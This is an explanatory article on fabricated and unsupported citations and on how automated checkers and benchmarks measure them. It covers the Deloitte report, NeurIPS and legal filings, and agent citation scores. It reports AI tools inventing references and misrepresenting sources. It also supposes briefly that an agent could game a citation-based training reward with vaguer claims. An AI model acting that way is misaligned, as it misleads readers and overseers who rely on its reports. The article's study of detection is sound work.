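Some fabricated references combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. İlter examined 9,012 references in 50 survey papers on language models and judged 13 to be fabricated, including nine of this "chimeric" kind. One had the correct arXiv number for a well-known paper, Self-Refine, but an invented list of authors and a title extended by "with GPT-4". A reader who looked up the number would have found the real paper and been reassured. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two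 of the nine, partly because it couldn't find the real work from some of the altered titles. One person made these judgments with an AI assistant, and nobody checked them independently.

### The Deloitte report

In 2025 both invented works and wrong details turned up in a report that Deloitte Australia had written for the government about a system for enforcing welfare recipients' obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was the client, has since released a list of doubtful references that a journalist sent it on 22 August. Two were books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, with publisher, year and page numbers. She confirmed that neither existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. A journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either. The fourth reference gave the right author, journal and issue for a real article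 by Terry Carney, but the wrong title.

In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte said its staff had given AI tools the full source list and the draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations in the required style. One of the tools ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both very old models now. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

Formatting apparently introduced the errors after the research was over, so checking the team's original source list would not have caught them. An existence check therefore has to run on the final text.

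Deloitte corrected the references and stood by its findings. The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11 and complained that the firm had not disclosed to it that AI caused the errors. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Deloitte would refund part of the fee.

### Invented references in accepted papers

Peer reviewers miss invented references too. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, used their company's tool to scan 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They published 100 references they had confirmed as hallucinated, from just over 50 papers. Some should have been obvious to anyone who read them, such as one by "Firstname Lastname and Others". Others arguably just have details wrong. For example, one is to a real paper but leaves out two authors, adds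 another and gives the wrong conference. Samar Ansari later classed 66 of the 100 as total fabrications and 27 as partly corrupted, according to Rao and colleagues.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used a stricter definition. They ignored wrong years and venues and counted only cited works that don't exist or whose author lists are substantially wrong. They still estimate that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contains at least two likely fabricated citations. This is several times the share on GPTZero's list, which includes only confirmed cases and so gives a minimum. The higher estimate may include false alarms because it counts likely cases. One of their scans cost about four cents per paper.

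Conference organisers have begun to run such checks. The computational linguistics conference ACL found citations to non-existent literature in over 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026. The organisers rejected the papers after experts confirmed the problems that software had flagged.

### When a search finds nothing

A source that is missing from one database is not necessarily fabricated. İlter learned this from a mistake in the first version of the same study, which reported in January 2026 that 17 per cent of citations in the survey papers did not lead to a source. In November, İlter withdrew that figure and put the rate of fabrication at 0.14 per cent.

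The original program read references from PDFs, where a DOI often ran into the text after it, and looked up the combined string. It also mistook fragments of tables for references. Of the 939 citations it flagged, the new procedure verified 652 as real works, and none was a fabrication. The program extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, including three that together contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

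A reference may be missing from the catalogues even if it was extracted correctly. İlter found 19 real works that were not in the indexes. The organisers of ICLR (2026), another machine-learning conference, reported that their checker flagged references whose titles authors had translated into English. At least three people reviewed every paper with flagged references.

Models can treat a failed search as proof that a source does not exist. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search several databases for each reference, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. It wrongly flagged 48 per cent of the genuine references, compared with 41 per cent without searches. In Shi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references from clean bibliographic records, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 messier genuine references from real manuscripts and other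 scholarly sources.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the overall rate of invented references without judging individual ones. It measures the share of references that match nothing in the databases and subtracts the corresponding share from the years before language models came into wide use. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives the resulting estimates for 2025 as 0.39 per cent for arXiv and 1.91 per cent for SSRN, a repository used mainly in the social sciences. The subtraction corrects for gaps in the databases only if those gaps stayed the same size. If authors now cite more blog posts or very new preprints, some of the increase is not due to invention.

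To call a single reference fabricated, a checker needs evidence against it as well as a failed search. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) required both in *Testing Our Foundations*, their study of computing education papers. Their software could not match 239 references in either of two databases, and they treated these only as candidates. They called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no such publication and the reference contained something demonstrably false, such as page numbers that the cited volume does not have. By that standard, the field's main symposium published three hallucinated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

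## Judging whether the source supports the claim

A lookup can confirm that Tarnwick Water published an annual report. To find out whether the annual report supports the sentence that cites it, a person or a program has to read both. Checkers that do this for whole reports usually split the text into claims, decide which of them need a source, pair each claim with its citations, fetch the cited text, and ask a model whether that text supports the claim. Developers make choices at every step, and the same set of citations can score 25 or 75 per cent depending on those choices.

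### From a report to a list of verdicts

The simplest unit to check is the sentence. Onweller and colleagues split reports into sentences with an ordinary parser, which also recognises common citation formats such as bracketed numbers, footnotes and inline links. The parser needs no language model and always gives the same result, but a sentence that states three facts gets only one verdict, so a reader can't tell which fact failed. Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026), in *Wyvern*, describe a report-writing system that uses a model to break each paragraph into single-fact claims.

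Models tend to split text into fewer claims than they should. In *DEER*, a benchmark for expert reports, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models' lists of claims with a reference list that averaged 7.2 claims per paragraph. GPT-5 mini averaged only 5.5, although a second model found that these covered 92 per cent of the reference content. GPT-5 mini had presumably merged some claims, and a merged claim fails if even one part of it is missing from the source.

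Not every claim needs a source. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and research agents by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, leaves sentences such as "That's a great question!" out of its count of unsupported statements. Han and colleagues sort claims into six types. Their software checks claims that have a citation and uncited claims whose support appears elsewhere in the report. It skips claims that are structural, unverifiable or without any identifiable support. Finding factual statements that have no source anywhere therefore requires a separate count of uncited claims.

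The sorting is also unreliable. The models' F1 scores were only 65 to 69, where 100 means no claims were missed or wrongly assigned.

Pairing claims with citations is difficult because writers often cite a source once and then rely on it for several sentences. Onweller and colleagues handle this with their fixed rule that a citation also covers the uncited sentences before it. Han and colleagues have a model identify the earlier sentences that a given sentence depends on, and then add the citations of those sentences:

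*V*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) = *C*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) ∪ ⋃<sub>*k*∈*R*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>)</sub> *C*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Here *C*(*s*) is the set of citations printed with sentence *s*, *R*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the set of earlier sentences that *s*<sub>*i*</sub> depends on, and *V*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the set of sources to check. If a report cites Tarnwick's annual report and adds two sentences later that "the fall was largest in winter", the software checks that sentence against the annual report too. Motetti and colleagues check each claim against everything its paragraph cites. This covers claims whose citation is a sentence away, but it can also count a claim as supported by a source that the writer cited for something else.

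The software then fetches the sources. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a tool that turns web pages into plain text, but it failed for about 15 per cent of addresses because of paywalls and missing pages. They left these sources out of their calculations. Reading a 140-page annual report to check one claim takes a lot of computation, so Wyvern first compares each claim with a summary of the source and opens the full text only if the summary doesn't seem to support the claim. If the summary contains the same mistake as the claim, Wyvern passes the claim without opening the full text.

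Some checkers use an entailment model, trained on pairs of texts to predict whether one follows from the other. Most recent studies instead give a general language model the claim, the source and instructions on how to judge them. This is cheap enough to do for whole reports. Han and colleagues paid $12.84 for GPT-5 mini to check 1,000 claims one at a time and $3.46 to check 1,000 in batches of 20, with no loss of accuracy. These models make mistakes, so most published support rates are a model's estimates.

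### Citation recall and precision

The idea behind these checks is older than report agents. In 2021 Hannah Rashkin and colleagues at Google proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, under which a statement passes if a reader would accept it with "according to the source" in front. Human raters applied the standard. In 2023 Tianyu Gao and colleagues at Princeton released ALCE, a benchmark that instead used an entailment model to judge each sentence and reported the results as citation recall and citation precision.

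Motetti and colleagues apply both measures to single claims. Let *f*(*c*, *R*) be 1 if the sources in *R*, read together, support claim *c*, and 0 if they don't. For a report with *N* claims, each with its own set of cited sources *R*<sub>*i*</sub>,

recall = (1/*N*) ∑<sub>*i*</sub> *f*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, *R*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Precision concerns the citations. Source *r* contributes to claim *c*<sub>*i*</sub> if it supports the claim alone or if the other sources fail to support the claim without it:

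*g*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, *r*) = 1 if *f*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, {*r*}) = 1 or *f*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, *R*<sub>*i*</sub> ∖ {*r*}) = 0, and otherwise 0

precision = ∑<sub>*i*</sub> ∑<sub>*r*∈*R*<sub>*i*</sub></sub> *f*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, *R*<sub>*i*</sub>) · *g*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, *r*) / ∑<sub>*i*</sub> |*R*<sub>*i*</sub>|

The factor *f*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, *R*<sub>*i*</sub>) makes a citation score zero if the claim as a whole is unsupported. Here is a short report with three claims and four citations (Ellerby, the neighbouring town, is also invented).

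| Claim | Cited sources | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Household water use in Tarnwick fell by 18 per cent | Tarnwick's annual report | Yes |
| B. Tarnwick households now use less water than Ellerby households | Both towns' annual reports | Only together |
| C. Most of the saving came from leaks inside the home | A web page explaining smart meters | No |

The sources support claims A and B but not C, so recall is 2/3. Claim A's citation supports it alone, so it counts. Claim B is a comparison that needs both of its citations, so both count. Claim C's citation doesn't count. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 3/4.

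Several studies of report agents use a simpler measure, in which the judge checks one claim against one source at a time. Under this measure, both of B's citations fail because neither annual report contains the comparison. Only A's citation passes, so the score is 1/4. The measure penalises reports that combine sources, which is much of what people want a research report to do.

Recall counts uncited claims as failures. In the earlier example, where 24 of 40 claims had a sound link, recall would be 0.6. Leaving out uncited claims raises the recall of Wyvern's own reports from 74 to 95 per cent.

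Precision can be too low when sources overlap. If claim B also cited a news item that repeated Tarnwick's figure, the checker could remove either the news item or Tarnwick's annual report and the claim would still be supported. It would therefore count both as superfluous, although the writer could delete only one of them. Precision for claim B would fall from 2/2 to 1/3.

Some researchers use the same or similar names for looser measures. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests systems on writing the related-work sections of research papers. It counts a citation as precise if the cited source supports at least one claim in the sentence, and a sentence as covered if the sources cited in it or in a neighbouring sentence support all its claims. The system is given a description of the paper, which also counts as a source for every sentence.

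These definitions can also affect how agents write, because developers use similar scores in training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) bases 20 per cent of an agent's training reward on the citation quality of its claims. An agent could raise that part of its reward by making fewer or vaguer claims, but half of the total reward depends on covering the required content, which should limit this.

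### Fourteen models in one research agent

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models in the same research agent on questions from two public benchmarks. The instructions required a particular citation format and a minimum amount of searching. The results, from May 2026, apply only to this set-up, and the model developers' commercial research products may do better or worse. The table gives percentages.

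| Model | Questions answered with a cited report | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90 | 99 | 96 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83 | 99 | 91 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 99 | 90 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93 | 97 | 84 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100 | 97 | 92 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 99 | 88 | 51.8 |
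| Pixtral Large | 17 | 100 | 65 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 94 | 81 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 95 | 83 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100 | 99 | 87 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 81 | 61 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 40 | 84 | 69 | 24.4 |

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked, and 94 per cent of its citations led to a page on the right topic, but the judge confirmed the facts for fewer than half. Newer versions of a model sometimes did worse. Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

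Onweller and colleagues suggest that models that cite more sources support their claims less well because they have to keep more sources distinct while writing. OpenAI's models produced the most citations and scored between 39 and 59 per cent, while Anthropic's scored as high as 77 per cent. But Anthropic's lead comes from two models, and its other three scored between 52 and 59 per cent, much like GPT-5.2 and Codex.

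The sample may be smaller than it looks. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3 and 96.7 per cent cannot result from 130 attempts. They would fit 30 attempts. If the sample was that small, differences of a few points between models may be due to chance.

### What happened when the agent could search more

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) that two of the models could make. The table gives the percentage of citations whose facts the judge confirmed.

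| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The paper's summary gives the average drop as about 42 per cent, but this figure is in percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell by 62 points, or 79 per cent of its starting score, and Opus 4.6 fell by 22 points, or 28 per cent. The average relative drop was 53 per cent. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls, whereas Opus 4.6 declined gradually. Links and relevance stayed above 92 per cent throughout.

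Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. This fits what Yu and colleagues call goal drifting, in which an agent's growing history distracts it from its task with side details. But an agent limited to two calls probably also writes a shorter report with simpler claims. With 150 calls, it can attempt specific figures and comparisons, which are harder to support and which a judge who sees one source at a time is more likely to reject. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask for the same claims at every call limit.

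The sample for Opus 4.6 also seems to have been small. At 50 calls, for example, 98.0 per cent of its links worked and the judge confirmed 61.2 per cent of its facts, which matches 48 and 30 out of 49 citations. With samples of that size, chance could move a score by ten points or more, so the downward trend over seven limits is more convincing than the change from any one limit to the next. Chance is also unlikely to explain a fall as large as GPT-5.4's.

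The scores in the two experiments don't match closely either. In the main test, where the frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored higher than it did here at any limit of 10 or more, and Opus 4.6 scored lower than it did here at any limit.

### How much the scoring rules lower the scores

A citation passes Onweller and colleagues' fact check only if the judge finds the facts supported by or consistent with the source. It fails if the source contradicts them, doesn't mention them or leaves the judge uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7 per cent, and the 52.3 per cent of its citations that failed may include correct ones that the judge couldn't confirm. The published scores don't separate these from contradictions.

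The amount of text the judge reads could matter as much. For the relevance test, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. They mention this cut only for that test, but if the fact check used the same shortened text, a correct citation to page 37 of an annual report would fail.

Two other studies show how much missing text can distort a score. Patel and colleagues had only titles and abstracts for the sources cited by human authors, and they warn that their automatic scores for those authors were too low. After checking a small sample by hand, they estimated that 90 per cent of the human authors' citations were precise and that the cited sources covered 85 per cent of sentences. Han and colleagues reduced costs by adding a retrieval step, which presumably gave the judge only selected parts of each source. With retrieval, the judge's F1 score fell from 91.6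 to 87.3 when it checked 20 claims at a time, and from 90.9 to 83.1 when it checked 10.

But shortened pages can't easily explain the whole result, because both models in the search experiment scored about 80 per cent at the lowest limit, presumably under the same rules. Shortening could account for the later decline only if longer searches led the agents to longer documents, which is possible because an agent may find news items first and technical reports later.

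The rule for assigning citations probably lowers scores too. If a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, the software tests all four against that source. If the writer meant the citation only for the last sentence, the software may count the other three as failures, where another checker would have recorded them as uncited claims. This lowers scores more for models that cite at the end of paragraphs than for models that cite every sentence, so the rule can also affect the ranking.

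The support rates seem to leave out questions for which a model produced no cited report, which raises the scores. If those questions counted as zero, Opus 4.5's rate would fall from 76.8 per cent to about 69 per cent.

### Tests of commercial agents in 2025

The benchmark that supplied some of these questions has its own test of citations, with higher results. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, had experts write 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. A model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each statement with the address it cites and merges duplicates. It then judges whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is

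(1/|*T*|) ∑<sub>*t*∈*T*</sub> *N*<sub>*s*,*t*</sub> / *N*<sub>*u*,*t*</sub>

where *T* is the set of tasks, *N*<sub>*u*,*t*</sub> the number of different statement–address pairs in the report for task *t*, and *N*<sub>*s*,*t*</sub> the number that the judge accepts. A report without citations scores 0. Because this is an average over tasks, short reports weigh as much as long ones. With 9 of 10 pairs supported in one report and 50 of 100 in another, accuracy is 70 per cent, although the judge accepted only 59 of 110 pairs.

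In April and May 2025, OpenAI's research agent scored 78 per cent, Google's 81, Grok's 84 and Perplexity's 90. Two Claude models with ordinary web search reached 94. The usual summary, 78 to 94 per cent, omits three of Perplexity's search models, which scored 39, 49 and 74.

A high score is a poor guide to how much checked information a report contains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94 per cent but gave about 10 supported statements per task, while Google's agent scored 81 per cent and gave 111. The measure also leaves out uncited statements, so a model can score well by citing only what is easy to support.

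Papernotes' *DeepResearch Bench*, a summary of the benchmark's later results, lists somewhat lower scores for the same commercial agents: 75 per cent for OpenAI, 78 for Google and 83 for Perplexity. An open LangChain agent running on GPT-5 scored only 33, so a strong model doesn't guarantee good citations.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected answers from public websites on 27 August 2025, using 303 questions, more than half of them on contested public issues. For each answer, their method fills in two tables of statements against sources. One marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it, whether cited or not. Citation accuracy is the share of citations in which the source supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the share of marks in the support table that also appear in the citation table.

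| System | Citation accuracy (%) | Citation thoroughness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3 | 27.1 |
| You.com ARI | 39.3 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4 | 17.9 |

The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3 per cent, so one of the two figures must be an error. Low thoroughness isn't always a fault. If five sources give the same figure, citing one is enough. It becomes a problem when the answer also cites the wrong source. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that search engines often made this mistake even though they had listed a page that supported the statement.

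The second table can also be used to find statements that none of the listed sources support. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that the share of relevant statements without support ranged from 12.5 per cent for GPT-5 Deep Research to 97.5 per cent for Perplexity. These figures need caution because, for three of the seven systems, the share of statements that were relevant and the share of relevant statements that were unsupported add up to exactly 100 per cent, and nothing in the definitions explains why they should.

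Perplexity's figure is also hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy. Its answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and three or four of those citations would have been accurate. If 97.5 per cent of the relevant statements had no support, nearly all the accurate citations must have been attached to statements that the judge classified as irrelevant.

### Accuracy is a different measure from support

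Some widely quoted figures measure whether statements are true. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours and cites code or a publication for every statement. Scientists judged 79.4 per cent of 102 statements from three of the agent's reports to be accurate.

The evaluators didn't see the cited code or papers. They checked statements by running their own analyses or searching the literature, so they would have passed a true statement with a useless citation and could have failed a statement that accurately reported a mistaken paper.

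The scientists confirmed 85.5 per cent of statements based on data analysis, 82.1 per cent of those based on the literature and 57.9 per cent of those that combined or interpreted the two. These percentages are consistent with 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 interpretive statements, the true rate for that type could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent. Still, interpretations plausibly fail more often, because the agent has to add a step that no source contains.

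In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to commercial legal research tools and checked the answers by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. The error rates of 17 to 33 per cent from this study, which are quoted in connection with court filings, are therefore percentages of whole answers. Longer answers have more chances to fail when errors are counted this way. If every citation had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, about 26 per cent of answers with six citations would contain at least one wrong citation.

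### One agent, two scores

Google's research agent scored 81 per cent in the test by Du and colleagues and 50 per cent about four months later in the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. Both studies judged one statement against one source at a time. Google may have changed the product in between, but the studies also used different questions and different judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the first, GPT-5 in the second). OpenAI's agent scored 78 and 79 per cent in the same two studies, although it had moved to a newer model by the second. A stricter standard for all agents in the second study therefore can't by itself explain the drop in Google's score.

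The table compares the studies' rules and results.

| Study | Date of the outputs | What has to be true for a pass | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | April–May 2025 | The cited page supports the statement | 78–90 for research agents |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | August 2025 | The cited page supports the statement; unreadable pages left out | 39–79 for research agents |
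| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | The source supports at least one claim in the sentence | 40 for OpenAI's research agent |
| Mitchener and colleagues | 2025 | A scientist finds the statement accurate | 79 for Kosmos |
| Onweller and colleagues | 2026 | The judge confirms the facts from the cited page | 39–77 for frontier models |

OpenAI's agent scored about half as high in the test by Patel and colleagues as in the other two, although their definition of a precise citation is the loosest of the three. Their task was probably harder, since the agent had to summarise research for specialists and could search only one repository of papers. Its sources fully covered 14 per cent of its sentences, while a simple pipeline that Patel and colleagues built reached 76 to 94 per cent, depending on the model. That pipeline filtered and ranked the papers before writing, so the difference may be due more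 to the system's design than to its model's ability.

Some of the remaining differences could come from how unreadable pages were counted. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues couldn't read 15 per cent of the addresses. If these were spread evenly over the citations and counted as failures, the figure for GPT-5 Deep Research would fall from 79 to 67 per cent.

Developers have since replaced all the models in these tests, and newer models don't necessarily do better. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims was about half that of the older GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 did far better with the four guidelines in that test than in the web research test by Onweller and colleagues, where it had to find its own sources and keep dozens of them apart.

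## How accurate automated checkers are

The checkers used to measure these support rates can miss bad citations or flag good ones. Researchers usually report a checker's recall, the share of bad citations it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Citation recall and citation precision are separate metrics that measure the quality of a report's citations, not the checker's accuracy. How far a reader can trust a flag or a pass also depends on what share of the citations are bad.

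### Missed errors and false flags

Suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of bad claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good ones. The table shows the results for two reports of 100 claims each.

| | 20 bad claims | 2 bad claims |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims flagged | 16 | 1.6 |
| Good claims flagged | 8 | 9.8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16 of 24 | 1.6 of 11.4 |
| Bad claims among those that pass | 4 of 76 | 0.4 of 88.6 |

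In the worse report, two flags in three are right, and about one in 19 of the claims that pass is still bad. In the better report, only about one flag in seven is right. The checker is equally good in both cases, but the better report has more good claims for it to flag by mistake. With *p* as the share of bad claims, *r* as the share of them that the checker catches and *f* as the share of good claims that it flags,

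precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The checker judges 88 claims correctly in the first report and about 90 in the second, but a program that passed every claim would judge 80 and 98 correctly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses this comparison to set its threshold, so if one claim in ten is wrong, a useful checker has to be more than 90 per cent accurate. That threshold assumes that missed errors and false alarms are equally harmful. If a missed error does far more harm, a less accurate checker can still be worth running.

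Kim and colleagues did the same calculation for programs that check bibliographic references, assuming that 2 per cent of references are bad. The table shows results for four of the models they tested, all of which judged references from memory without a search. The last column applies the formula above.

| Model | Faulty references flagged (%) | Genuine references flagged (%) | Flags that would be right (%) |
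|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6 | 5.0 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6 | 16.1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7 | 22.8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1 | 70.2 | 3 |

The model whose flags are most often right misses more than half of the faulty references. Kim and colleagues did better by having their own lookup program handle the clear cases and a model investigate the rest. This combination caught 99 per cent of faulty references but also flagged 3.7 per cent of genuine ones, so about a third of its flags would be right. However, they developed the program alongside the test and treat the result as an upper bound.

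The false-flag rates are also unstable. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2 per cent of the genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4 per cent in September. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41 to 76 per cent on papers published after its training data ended, because it tended to flag references it didn't recognise.

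### Checking case citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) directly estimated how many citations in legal documents are bad in *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study from May. They started with real filings that cited invented cases and wrote 92 prompts that could have produced them. They gave the prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then looked up the cases the models cited, about 8,000 in all. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the name didn't match the volume and page.

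The share of invented citations was around 25 per cent for GPT-3.5, 1.23 per cent for the best release of GPT-4o and 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1. The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is too large to be chance. The newer models in the study also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to look up. The study doesn't mention a search tool, and a model that looks cases up would probably invent fewer. OpenAI has since replaced all eight models.

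To test checkers, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements by older language models of what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand. GPT-5 worked through the test excerpts as an agent that could look up citations in CourtListener, search the web and search within a decision. It kept a written list of what it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled.

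Liu and colleagues later revised the paper, reporting somewhat different results for GPT-5 and adding a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The table gives the percentage of errors each agent caught, followed by its precision.

| Error | What Liu and colleagues changed | GPT-5, May version | GPT-5, revised | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Citation to an invented series of law reports | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
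| Wrong name | Name or citation of another real case | 97.1 | 100.0 | 83.8 |
| Wrong page | Another page of the same decision | 18.2 | 52.8 | 3.6 |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced by synonyms | 82.6 | 95.2 | 71.7 |
| Misrepresentation | What the court decided | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| All errors | | 82.8 | 84.4 | 62.8 |
| Precision | | 47.6 | 40.8 | 76.1 |

The overall recall of 82.8 per cent in the May version is probably too high. The rates for the five kinds of error give an overall recall of about 77 per cent, and the scoring rule could count an error twice if the checker flagged it twice. The figures agree in the revised version.

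Finding every non-existent case was easier here than it would be in real court filings, where invented citations often name a real reporter series, as the one for Twigg did. A citation to "Cal. Rptr. 4th" fails at the first lookup because that series doesn't exist.

More than half of GPT-5's flags were wrong, even though about a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error. The May figures imply roughly three false flags for every ten correct citations. If the agent performed the same way on a GPT-5.1 brief in which 6.57 per cent of the cases were invented, it would catch nearly all the invented ones, but only about one flag in five would point to an invented case. A few apparent false alarms were real mistakes by human lawyers, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for Plyler v. Doe, and Liu and colleagues corrected their labels.

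Many other false flags came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. About a tenth of the citations in the collected briefs had no match there, mostly because they used numbers from Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial services. The May test included 129 correct citations of this kind. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24.0 per cent of them, while Qwen3.5, a smaller open model, flagged 65.9 per cent. The weaker models apparently treated a missing entry as proof that a citation was invented, while GPT-5 more often kept looking. For example, when CourtListener had nothing for "1996 WL 451054", GPT-5 searched the web and found a court document in a university archive that gave the same number and the name of the plaintiff, Joy Evans.

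Closed databases also explain much of the trouble with page references. American court decisions are in the public domain, but the official page numbers come from commercial publishers' editions, and free copies often lack them. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text, so even a very capable agent couldn't have checked page references to them. Both versions of the study used GPT-5, and its improvement from 18.2 to 52.8 per cent also suggests that the model wasn't the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues point out that commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query, so litigants without a subscription have to use a worse checker. In Canada, a free database, CanLII, covers nearly all court decisions since 2001.

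The agent could also run out of actions. Liu and colleagues allowed 30 per excerpt. GPT-5 used 16.9 on average, although a typical excerpt cited only two cases, and it hit the limit in 36.7 per cent of excerpts. Running out of actions caused 25 per cent of the missed errors they examined in the May version and 36.7 per cent in the revised one. A higher limit would help, but GPT-5 also wasted actions, such as by repeating failed lookups. The longest brief they collected has more than 1,000 citations. GPT-5 used about five actions per citation, so checking that brief would take about 5,000 actions.

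### When specialists judge the claims

Liu and colleagues knew most of the right answers because they had planted the errors. For the claims that agents write themselves, researchers usually treat experts' judgements as the truth. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, March 2026) tested how reliable those judgements are.

The specialists who judged the claims had PhD-level training, and each proposed research questions in a field where they had published. AI agents wrote reports answering the questions, and each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about judging. They then decided whether the scientific literature as a whole supported each claim, which is harder than comparing the claim with one cited page. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a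 missing qualifier. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on them.

Working alone, they judged 60.8 per cent of the known-answer claims correctly. They would have scored about 80 per cent by rejecting every claim, so most of their mistakes were probably in accepting planted errors.

In three further rounds, a checking agent gave its own verdict and reasons for each claim. Where it disagreed with the current label, the specialist decided which side had the better evidence. Accuracy rose to 80.4 per cent after the second round, 85.3 per cent after the third and 90.9 per cent after the fourth. The agents improved from round to round, but some of the gain may have come from the specialists looking at the same claims again.

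Huang and colleagues break down the results of one round, apparently the first with an agent. In 22.4 per cent of the known-answer claims, the specialists were wrong at first and changed their answer after a correct agent challenged them. In 2.8 per cent, they gave up a correct answer after a wrong agent challenged them. In another 11.2 per cent, the specialist and the agent were both wrong, and all of the final labels were wrong.

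The team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, searches for documents, summarises them and then goes back to them with detailed questions. It was 83.4 per cent accurate with GPT-4.1 and 87.2 per cent with GPT-5, compared with 52.5 to 58.5 per cent for four older fact-checking programs. The GPT-5 results imply that it caught about 80 per cent of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of supported ones, rates similar to those of the imaginary checker above. With GPT-4.1 it cost $1.16 per claim, roughly 90 times what Han and colleagues paid for a judge that reads only the sources it is given. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to 21 cents per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3 per cent.

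DeepFact-Eval was also the agent that challenged the specialists in the last two rounds, so the labels used to score it include some of its own corrections. This may inflate its score.

### Using human labels as truth

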